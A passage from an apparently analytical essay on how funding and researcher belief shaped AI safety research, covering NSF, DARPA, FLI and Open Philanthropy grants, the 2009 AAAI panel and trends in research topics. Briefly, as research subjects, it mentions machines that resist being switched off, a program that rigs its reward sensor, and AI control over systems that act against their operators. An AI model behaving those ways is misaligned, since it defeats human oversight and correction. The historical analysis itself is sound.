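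A subject without a programme also lacks specialists to review it. If the Robust Intelligence programme had existed in 2005, two years before it began, its director would have had to send the off-switch proposal to experts in planning, logic or machine learning. They could have checked the mathematics, but they had no shared standard for judging whether the question was important or what a good first result would look like. The second criterion, benefit to society, might have helped a project meant to prevent a catastrophe, but only if the reviewers thought the catastrophe possible. The NSF turns down most proposals, so one that puzzles its reviewers will usually lose to one they admire, even if nobody dislikes it.

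This argument is based on procedure, and the evidence that could test it is in the NSF's confidential files. The proposal may have had a better chance than the argument implies, because program directors can overrule reviewers and the NSF's process suits small projects. The National Research Council says that peer review at the NSF worked well for individual projects but was unlikely to support large teams, which ARPA preferred. A request from two theorists for $200,000 a year was normal at the NSF but unusually small for DARPA.

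The researchers could also have presented the project as work in an established field. Weld and Etzioni's paper had NSF funding and was recognisably a contribution to planning. The off-switch problem could similarly have become a paper on decision theory that mentioned very capable machines in only one sentence of the introduction. That would probably have been the best way to get funding. But reviewers would then have judged later proposals by what they added to decision theory, and the researchers would have had little reason to return to the subject of very capable machines.

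### Products and publications

A company can start or end a research project without any of this procedure. James and Janet Baker, who had studied speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975. Their program recognised a vocabulary of 1,000 words but needed about an hour to decode one sentence. The National Research Council reports that they left in 1979, frustrated that IBM would not bring simpler systems to market. They went to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. In 1982 they founded their own firm, Dragon Systems, which survived its first years partly on government contracts. It launched a successful dictation program for continuous speech in 1997.

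The Bakers' subject had an obvious market, but it still lost one corporate sponsor, and the Bakers were disappointed at another. The off-switch problem had no market in 2005, because no customer owned a machine that might resist being switched off. A company may also hold back useful work that threatens its existing sales. According to the National Research Council, IBM did pioneering research on a faster kind of processor but was slow to sell it because it feared losing mainframe customers. Companies have even more reason to hold back research that might conclude that a profitable product should not be sold.

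Company researchers can also show their value through publications. Koch and Peterson found that it became normal for companies to publish papers and release datasets and software. This kept university researchers working on questions that interested the companies, and helped train the PhD students the companies later hired. University and company researchers thus came to compete for the same records. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power is the easiest route because some improvement is "guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

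The available figures on industry's share of AI research measure different things:

- **1985 to 1996:** the number of AI-related patents granted each year in the United States rose from about 100 to more than 900, and companies held the vast majority. Looser rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase.
- **2011 to 2014:** Google founded Google Brain in 2011, Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.
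- **2022:** the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, and Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

These figures suggest that companies gained most of their present lead after 2011, when neural networks began to justify very large investments in data and computers. But neither they nor the newest figure, companies' 90% share of notable AI models in 2024, measures industry's share of all AI research before 2015. Government agencies still had a great deal of influence over university research for most of the years in which MIRI and FHI were looking for support.

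Koch and Peterson also tested whether the field narrowed. They searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences for words associated with five technical approaches, and estimated how quickly papers on each appeared. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013. Papers on the other approaches stayed at about the same level, so their share of a fast-growing field fell. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks, since the safest way for researchers to set a new record was to slightly improve the current record-holder. They also attribute it to cheap graphics chips, large datasets and the companies that owned the most chips and data.

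Their count shows a narrowing of methods, but not necessarily of questions, because researchers can use deep learning to study speech, proteins or the safety of deep learning itself. Having one dominant method might even make safety research easier, because a result about one system is more likely to apply to others. The count also ends in 2018, and the narrowing it found began only two years before 2015.

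More recently, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticizes a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and profit from their use. Companies in that position have little reason to add a test their own products might fail, unless customers or governments ask for it.

A corporate laboratory was nevertheless the only place where the off-switch project needed no formal approval. Some laboratories let senior researchers follow their own interests, and by 2015, $200,000 a year was less than a leading company spent on one researcher. An employee who cared about the problem could work on it as long as their manager did not object.

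## Whether funding or disbelief kept the research from being done

The case for blaming funders is that researchers would have worked on AI safety if somebody had paid them, but nobody was willing to. The best evidence comes from 2015, when a philanthropist offered money and researchers asked for about 15 times as much as was available. But opinion about AI had also changed by then. Six years earlier, a panel of leading researchers had considered the danger of losing control of AI and mostly doubted it.

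### The case against the funders

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some researchers would have done AI safety research in the narrow sense if a funder had paid for it.
2. No funder would pay.
3. So funders' habits explain why there was so little of it.

Researchers did not have to be worried about AI to be willing to do this research. A logician might take a grant to study self-modifying programs because the mathematics is interesting. It also would not have taken many such researchers to expand the narrow field. It spent $1.75 million in 2014, so thirty more people with average NSF computing grants would have more than quadrupled its spending.

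Some funders did pay for AI safety research. Donors had supported MIRI and FHI for years, and federal grants had helped pay for Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, therefore overstated the case when he said in an interview that all investment so far had gone into making AI systems more intelligent (Carrier Management, 2015). A more defensible claim is that the big funders would rarely pay for such research if the applicant said plainly what it was for.

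The Future of Life Institute designed its 2015 call for proposals to support research that it believed was too long-term, speculative or uncommercial to happen otherwise. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) said that a good candidate for its grants would "generally not be a good candidate for funding by the NSF", DARPA or companies. Francesca Rossi, who presided over the main international AI conference and won one of the grants, said that the programme filled a gap in the world's research funding. Both had reasons to think this gap existed, but neither pointed to a proposal that another funder had rejected.

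The best evidence for the rival explanation, disbelief, is that few researchers who were free to study AI safety did so. ARPA's early grantees could choose their own questions and did not choose this one. Tenured professors could have worked on the off-switch problem without a grant. If many of them had thought the danger serious, more would have studied it unpaid, as Hibbard did on his pension.

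A researcher who never applied for funding could fit either explanation. She may have thought the danger silly, in which case disbelief kept her from applying. But if she took it seriously and didn't apply because she expected the NSF to reject her, the funders are partly responsible even though they never turned her down.

### What leading researchers thought in 2009

The AAAI panel that Hibbard mentions is the best record of expert opinion from before 2015. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set it up in 2008 as AAAI president and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Milind Tambe, who had each co-written one of the early papers on harmless agents or on learning what people want.

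After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, thought the two meetings were only partly comparable. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving new technique, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

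One of the panel's three groups considered the fear that people might lose control of AI, and its members were as sceptical as Hibbard reports. They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also wanted to turn attention back to shorter-term problems.

Even so, they wanted research on unexpected outcomes, meaning methods for understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do. Some wanted technical work to better define an intelligence explosion, which might show how likely one was. A second group recommended research on machines that explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties.

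The second group also discussed criminals and hostile governments that might use AI in computer viruses. Its members knew of no such case but wanted to invest in defences before one appeared, so they had no general objection to studying dangers that did not exist yet. They found AI-driven viruses easy to imagine, while their colleagues in the first group were not convinced that a machine could escape human control on a large scale. This looks like disbelief in one particular danger, and that disbelief would have existed whatever the funders did.

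But someone who blames the funders can cite the same report. Horvitz and Selman hoped that the panel's findings would help guide "new research investments", and if a believer had applied to the NSF in 2010, sceptics like those on the panel might well have reviewed the application. The majority's disbelief would then explain why most researchers never asked for money, and also why the few who wanted to do the work got too little funding to do much of it.

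The report, a summary by two chairmen, does not record who disagreed or how strongly. Its 25 authorities were not a representative sample of the profession. Younger researchers may have been more worried, or more willing to try an odd subject.

### The 2015 call for proposals

Nobody can rerun the years before 2015 with more money. The nearest thing to an experiment is the Future of Life Institute's call, which Open Philanthropy described as the first formal call for proposals in the field. It worked like this:

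1. The institute opened the call on 22 January 2015, according to Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*. Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a draft budget and a CV.
2. Reviewers screened the summaries, and the institute invited some applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May, or 20 pages for a research centre.
3. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide which to fund.
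4. The institute announced the winners on 1 July, for projects lasting up to three years.

Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 won. Elon Musk's donation supplied $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million after deciding that the institute would otherwise have to reject good proposals. This gives:

- success rate: 37 ÷ 300 ≈ 12%
- mean grant: ($6,000,000 + $1,186,000) ÷ 37 ≈ $194,000

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 grants, which total $6.70 million, a mean of about $181,000. Nick Bostrom's new policy research centre received $1.5 million of the total, and the median grant was $125,000. The institute expected most projects to last two or three years, so a typical winner got less for the whole project than an average NSF computing grant paid in one year.

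The applicants had asked for $105 million. Their success rate was about half the 23% rate at the NSF's computing directorate the year before. In less than six weeks, hundreds of people had offered to do research in an area where Farquhar could find only two active organisations in 2014. This is strong evidence that researchers were willing to do this work, at least by 2015.

It is weaker evidence about the narrow field than the total suggests. The first application took little work, since the summary of an ordinary project was only 300 to 500 words, so some applicants may not have been very serious. The call was also open to any project to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial", and the institute expected to spend only about half the money on computer science. One winner studied tax policy for an automated economy, and another organised a conference on AI and the future of work.

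At least ten of the 32 winning research projects had summaries that discussed machines about as intelligent as people or more so. Together, these projects received about $1.27 million. If the same share of the 300 applications had dealt with such machines, about 90 applications would have done so. The real number was probably lower, because the institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable. But even 50 would have been a lot for such a small field.

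Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Baidu. It thought they were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's estimate had implied.

### What else had changed by 2015

Other things besides funding had changed by the time of the call. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed it. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* mentions the book's success just before describing the new grant.

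The heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind signed the open letter of January 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk gives the letter as his reason for donating, saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. By his account, the change in what researchers said publicly led to the money, whereas the case against the funders requires the money to have come first.

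It is hard to tell how much researchers' beliefs had changed. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signatories thought they were supporting research on loss of control, because the letter also covered many other issues. Signing may have shown only that the subject had become respectable, but that mattered too, because a young researcher could now propose such work without looking like a crank.

Five members of the 2009 panel were among the winners in 2015:

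| Panel member | Subject of the 2015 project | Grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas Dietterich | AI that stays cautious in situations its designers did not foresee | $200,000 |
| David Parkes | Economic rules for large numbers of interacting AI systems | $200,000 |
| Bart Selman | Whether and how fast AI could pass from human-level to superhuman | $24,950 |
| Manuela Veloso | Robots that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
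| Michael Wellman | The danger that trading programs pose to financial markets | $200,000 |

Veloso's project fits the funding explanation quite well. She served on a panel that asked for research on machines that explain themselves, and six years later she had a grant to do that research. But she noted in her abstract that explanation was an old topic in AI, so she may have had other ways to pay for the work.

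Selman's case fits the disbelief explanation better. In 2009 he and Horvitz reported that AI was progressing slowly and that the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. In 2015 he wrote that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI on a range of tasks within one or two decades, and he proposed to study how quickly machines might improve after that. This is close to the work some panel members had wanted in 2009. $24,950 is a small sum for a professor at a leading university, so lack of money can hardly have been the main obstacle. He seems to have changed his mind about whether the question was worth asking, or at least whether he could ask it in a grant application.

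The technology had changed as well. The institute justified acting in 2015 by arguing that AI had become successful enough to make safety research timely. Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology won $121,642 to predict when a deep neural network is about to make a mistake. His proposal cited recent studies in which changes to an image too slight for a person to see had made such networks fail. An applicant in 2005 could not have cited those studies, even if funding had been available.

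Daniel Weld, who co-wrote the 1994 "call to arms", is perhaps the best example of a willing researcher. He had wanted the research for two decades and took it up when a funder offered money for it, winning $200,000 in 2015 to work on programs that can tell good side effects from bad ones. Yet in his abstract he justified the project by pointing to recent progress in self-driving cars and programs that play video games.

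Other applicants may have attached a new label to work they were already doing. The Future of Life Institute tried to prevent this by saying in *An International Request for Proposals* that it would not fund attempts at "fishing for money", in which researchers recast an existing programme to suit the call. But it can be hard to tell recasting a programme from extending it. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon had already built a tool for verifying machines that combine software with physical motion, and had used it on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. He openly proposed to adapt the tool to AI, which was a reasonable use of $200,000 but does not show that he had been waiting for somebody to fund AI safety.

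Some projects would probably have happened without the call, which counts against the claim that no funder would pay. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that other funders would have paid for some of them, though it doubted this was true of most. It was explaining its own grant, so it had no reason to exaggerate how many winners could have found money elsewhere.

### How the rules affected deep learning

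Even a sympathetic funder's rules can leave research undone. Deep learning was the most active part of AI in 2015, but of the 37 projects, only Li's had deep networks in its title. A $20,000 project by Kaj Sotala on how AI might learn human values also planned to use deep learning. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented and suggested that the call's rules might be partly responsible.

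One rule capped overheads at 15%. Overheads are what a university charges a grant for buildings, administration and other shared costs. If those costs exceed the cap, the university has to cover the difference or ask for an exception, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their university.

The advice on budgets was more confusing. The institute had announced project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but after the first round, on the advice of its expert reviewers, it told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Twelve of the 37 grants were for less than that. At the cost Farquhar assumed for a company's safety researcher, $100,000 would have paid for four months' work.

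Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because a long proposal seemed too much work for so little money. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. The institute also would not pay for expensive computing facilities, which gave researchers who wanted to train large networks another reason to hesitate.

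The institute had to spend Musk's donation over three years, at $2 million a year, so it could not use the whole sum if it funded any projects that ended early. Open Philanthropy's money removed this problem for shorter projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their budgets over a longer period.

None of this proves that the rules kept deep learning researchers away. Open Philanthropy never asked applicants why they withdrew, and deep learning researchers may have been less interested in safety than logicians and philosophers were. But the call is a poor test of whether deep learning researchers, whose methods soon dominated the field, would have done the work for adequate pay.

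### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Even if researchers did not believe in the risk, a funder could have tried to pay them to study it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much it costs to persuade scientists this way, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for calls on subjects it chooses. Myers examined which scientists answered these calls.

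To measure how far a scientist would have to move from earlier work to answer a funding call, he used a program that compares the call's text with the scientist's earlier papers. Two texts count as similar if both often use the same rare terms. He then compared how strongly familiar work and money attract scientists, allowing for the fact that scientists also consider how many rivals are likely to apply.

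Familiarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that earlier work in the top 1% for similarity to the call had about 100 times the effect on a scientist's chance of applying as earlier work at the 80th percentile.

Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took about a fourfold increase in funding. Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year in the abstract of an earlier version of the study, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018). A move of this size is small. In the online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. His three examples of what might come next, spaced one standard deviation apart, are all still in virology: a dengue vaccine, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes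 in viruses.

The Future of Life Institute's mean grant was $194,000, or about $65,000 a year if spread over three years. Myers's figure is about 15 times as much. The gap was wider still for applicants who didn't yet know the results, because $7.186 million divided among 300 applicants is about $24,000 each.

If AI researchers were as hard to move as medical scientists, the call cannot have drawn many of them far from their usual work. Most applicants must already have been working on something close to its subject, or have wanted to change for reasons other than money. A funder could have recruited these researchers cheaply, but recruiting those who thought the subject pointless would have cost much more. A similar call in 2010 might have found some such researchers, though presumably fewer, since the book, the letter and the progress in deep learning came later.

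Changing subject probably costs less in AI than in medicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist mainly needs time to read. Graduate students have less to give up than professors, and the institute said that applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject. But specialised knowledge and personal taste also discourage scientists in any field from changing subject. Even if moving an AI researcher cost only a fifth as much as moving a biomedical one, it would cost $200,000 a year, about three times the institute's average.

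Targeted research has high costs, but Myers found that the calls for it seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

His study also weakens the excuse that funders had nobody to fund. NIH staff told him that they use calls for proposals to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed the agency's mental health institute, said calls were also meant to open up relatively neglected fields and support risky work that might fare badly in ordinary peer review. Public funders therefore had a known way to get around sceptical reviewers, but according to Open Philanthropy, nobody used it for AI safety before the Future of Life Institute did. However, someone inside an agency would first have had to think the subject worth the trouble, and disbelief could prevent that too.

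Disbelief, or plain lack of interest, therefore looks like the main reason for the gap before 2000, when researchers with money and freedom didn't work on the subject and no organisation was asking for the research. Between 2000 and 2014, lack of money held back the few people who wanted to do it, while most of the profession remained unconvinced. By 2015 there were more willing researchers than grants. We can only guess how many would have come forward in an earlier year such as 2008.

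### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be the proposals that the NSF rejected before 2015, together with their reviews. If researchers had submitted dozens of proposals on controlling very capable AI, the claim that nobody asked for funding would be wrong. The reasons for rejection would matter as much as the number of proposals, because a reviewer might have found the mathematics weak or dismissed the danger as science fiction, and only the second would be evidence that disbelief affected funding. At DARPA, a historian would have to look for programme ideas that managers raised and their directors turned down.

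The Future of Life Institute's files could also help, because every full proposal had to list the senior researchers' current and pending grants, with sources and amounts. These lists would show whether applicants were seeking money for the same work elsewhere. Open Philanthropy read the rejected proposals but says it cannot share them.

With access to the panel's rankings, a researcher could compare the projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. The two groups should have been about equally good, and their leaders about equally interested. If most of the narrow losers did the research anyway, a lack of money was not the obstacle. If they dropped it, the funding explanation would be much stronger, at least for 2015. The last of the multi-year grants were due to end in August 2018, so the researcher could also check which winners kept working on safety after their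 funding ended.

The hardest people to find would be those who had an idea in 2005 and never wrote it up because they expected a rejection. Some may have asked an NSF program director for advice, and those emails might survive. Interviews would be less reliable, since June Jeon found that scientists can mistake financial pressure for free choice.

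## How philanthropic money changed the questions studied

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were mostly small and lasted no more than three years. Open Philanthropy then became the main donor to AI safety research. Its money helped create many of the field's jobs and institutions and support many of its students. It had less effect on which technical questions researchers studied, because advances in AI kept changing what seemed worth studying. Donors had a clearer effect on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded a large policy research centre, three years before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

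### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the subject was important, neglected and tractable, meaning that work on it could achieve something.

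On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI might cause a global catastrophe if somebody misused it or it pursued the wrong goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, but he thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the expense.

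On neglectedness, Karnofsky had found only a few organisations working on the subject, and their staff had little contact with experienced machine learning researchers. Elon Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's programme but was now concentrating on OpenAI, which was a non-profit laboratory at the time. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale. Some government funders were interested, but he wrote that they "appear to operate under heavy constraints". He did not say which funders he meant or what constrained them, so the remark adds only a little to the case against DARPA and the NSF.

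His biggest doubt had been about tractability. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety work would be useless. He gave it less weight after he came to think that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and researchers had described problems they could already work on. One was how to stop a program rewarded through a sensor from making the sensor always report the maximum. Such a program might behave well in every test and find this strategy only later, when it knew more about the world.

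Karnofsky and his colleagues also asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the others they spoke with had never spent much time on the question. Inattention, rather than disbelief or a lack of money, may therefore explain why many researchers had not worked on it.

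At this stage Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff time than by money, and it saw few projects it could fund immediately. Applicants had asked the Future of Life Institute for $105 million a year earlier, but the institute was open to almost any project to make AI more robust or beneficial, while Karnofsky cared most about global catastrophes. There were probably many researchers willing to take safety money but few with a plan for the problems he had in mind.

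### How a grant changes what researchers study

The simplest way for a donor to influence research is to pay for a particular topic. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $277,435 over three years to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, to study what would happen if ordinary software gradually accumulated into human-level AI, with no single company or country in control. Hanson had planned to move on to other research if he did not get the money, and Open Philanthropy was fairly confident that no other funder would support the project. This is unusually direct evidence that a grant changed what somebody studied. But Hanson had drawn up the plan before Open Philanthropy showed any interest, so the donor was choosing among his existing ideas.

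Donors can also pay people to enter a field. In June 2018 MIRI received $150,000 for stipends to help programmers leave their jobs and retrain. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recorded the grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Much more of the training took place at universities. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that the organisation was supporting students through grants to their professors and planning a fellowship for PhD students. He expected many of the best ideas to come from students who had started thinking about safety early in their careers.

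Dewey described Open Philanthropy's interests as "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate, so its staff spent a lot of time talking to professors and students about which projects to pursue. Academics who came to a trial workshop took up ideas close to their existing fields but approached them in a way that was closer to the donor's concerns. A funding record would not show this kind of influence, because the grant might be listed only as "machine learning".

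Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records the first big grant, $5,555,550 over five years to found a centre led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the outcome.

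Russell, a prominent safety researcher, was receiving public money, though not necessarily for safety research, but a philanthropist could commit to five years of a new institution while an NSF decision was still months away. The centre's collaborators included Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, who had sat on the sceptical 2009 panel. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It evidently remained satisfied, because it later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

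A grant can also make a subject respectable. Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because it feared that a larger one would look like a strong endorsement. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on safety, for fear of being associated with MIRI. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* attributes the change mainly to a very positive review by a machine learning researcher highly regarded in the field. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

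Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 is harder to classify. It was more than five times the Berkeley grant and was for general support rather than a particular topic. It came with a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, which Karnofsky took. Dewey called it "a really active partnership". The donor's approval may have reassured safety researchers considering OpenAI, but nobody has measured that. Critics think the grant helped a company that later sped up a dangerous race. Its defenders answer that OpenAI already existed and would have grown anyway, and that someone on the board needed to press for safety. Neither side can easily show what the seat achieved, because board members mostly exert influence in private.

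### Checking the records

Seeing whether these grants changed the field's questions requires comparing funding with research over time. One attempt at this is a dataset compiled in 2026, which covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million, and counts preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) on 23 topics. In this dataset, funding and publications on the same topic often grew at different times.

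The event counts are the weakest evidence because they depend on what the compiler collected. Work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the first figure represents only six of nine events, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly.

The sums of money need checking too. According to the dataset, Open Philanthropy gave $6.56 million for AI safety in 2016. That is exactly what Sebastian Farquhar estimated the whole field spent that year, so one might suspect that somebody copied the wrong number. The donor's own records suggest otherwise. Besides the grants to Berkeley, MIRI and Hanson, there were two smaller ones. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) concerns a digital rights group, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*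 (2017) a small research organisation. Together the five grants come to the same total:

| Recipient, 2016 | Grant |
| --- | --- |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 |
| MIRI | $500,000 |
| Robin Hanson | $277,435 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 |
| AI Impacts | $32,000 |
| **Total** | **$6,563,985** |

The match with Farquhar's figure therefore looks like a coincidence. It depends on the $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added to Hanson's grant in July 2017, without which the total would round to $6.55 million. Open Philanthropy's total also includes money promised for up to five years, whereas Farquhar counted money in the year the work was done. The total would be $100,000 higher if it included another early grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*.

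Musk's $10 million came before Open Philanthropy's money, so the dataset is wrong to present Open Philanthropy as the field's first big donor. Open Philanthropy's grants for 2015 and 2016 together come to less than $8 million.

Gaps in the list of grants matter more for the comparison between money and research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, supposedly produced 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict at the field's average rate. That calculation uses only $1.04 million in grants. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a non-profit, for interpretability research, and this cannot be included in the smaller figure. Adding it brings the ratio down to about 11:

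- 37 × 1.04 ÷ (1.04 + 2.6) ≈ 10.6

Companies' spending on their own interpretability teams is also missing. Interpretability may still have received less grant money than its output would suggest, but the records are far too incomplete to support a figure as precise as 37.

### Which topics rose and which faded

MIRI's mathematical work on idealised agents is the obvious candidate for a research topic that ended because of a donor. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with the help of four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, and compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning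 led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged how uncertain this judgement was, and MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. One exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-referential reasoning, which its outside reviewer found technically impressive.

But the donor continued to fund the subject, with a 2017 grant meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In 2021 MIRI received another $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Despite this funding, research on idealised agents dwindled, and in 2024 MIRI turned from research to communications and policy. By then the most capable AI systems were large neural networks, which were very different from the agents in MIRI's proofs.

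Research on learning human values had a different fate. The Berkeley centre made it a main subject, with philanthropic money. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a related method, in which a program learns from people's ratings of its behaviour. Dewey thought it very promising but said that Open Philanthropy was not funding the collaboration or directly involved in it, although it had just given OpenAI $30 million for general support. Companies later used the method to train chatbots, and the number of preprints grew enormously:

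| Preprints | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback and related methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety overall, each paper counted once | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The dataset has no grants for learning from human feedback. Donors had supported some of the people and ideas behind it, but its later growth came mainly from companies that wanted their products to follow instructions. Most papers on the method are now ordinary machine learning research, and few of their authors are likely to think of themselves as safety researchers.

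Interpretability research grew about tenfold over the same four years, roughly as much as the whole field. Starting in 2020, Christopher Olah, one of the four advisers who had assessed MIRI, led an influential series of articles on circuits inside neural networks. Most of the traceable grants for interpretability came after researchers at companies had shown what was possible.

Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tries to deceive its users. Two non-profit groups, ARC Evals and Apollo Research, started in 2022 and 2023, once there were general-purpose models worth testing. The dataset shows no grants for evaluations before 2024, but this is another gap in its coverage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, gave ARC's evaluation team $325,000 and Apollo $882,000 in 2023. The dataset includes only yearly totals for that fund, so its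 grants can't be sorted by topic. The dataset also shows only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, whereas Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference work, lists a single gift of $10 million to the think tank RAND in September 2025. With these grants included, money for evaluations seems to have followed the research by months rather than years.

In research on AI control, the money came first. AI control means getting useful work out of an AI system while limiting the damage it could do if it acted against its operators. Redwood Research, the non-profit most closely associated with it, opened in 2021 and received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $10.7 million the next. It had a formal research programme on control only by 2023, so the donor had backed the group before it settled on the topic that made it known. Karnofsky had recommended this approach in 2016,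 arguing that building a field means supporting groups largely for their leadership and mission.

### Governance and advocacy

Governance is the best example of donors leading. In 2017 Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", because no academic discipline had people who knew both geopolitics and machine learning. Two years later, before any product had made AI policy urgent for most politicians, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

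In the dataset, annual grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase described there as a reaction to ChatGPT. But the series omits the Georgetown grant, which would add $11 million a year from 2019 if spread evenly. With it included, a large part of the increase came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The donor's opinions also influenced the kind of governance work people did. In 2016 Karnofsky thought regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. He worried that anyone paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have a reason to seek as much attention as possible, which might lead to bad laws. He preferred careful, independent analysis, even if it only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

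Governance money still favours research over campaigning. In a survey commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens cites quick estimates that work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. He thinks this is a mistake, because research reduces risk only if governments or companies act on it. A defender of the donors could reply that a clumsy campaign may turn politicians against AI safety as a whole, and that bad laws are harder to withdraw than flawed research. Dickens accepts that advocacy can backfire but thinks somebody has to take the risk eventually.

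### Did better AI lead and money follow?

The argument that funding led the change in research questions rests on the institutions it supported. Russell's students, Redwood's staff and MIRI's retrained programmers needed funding before they could publish anything. Research takes years, so grants made in 2018 may have contributed greatly to papers published in 2023.

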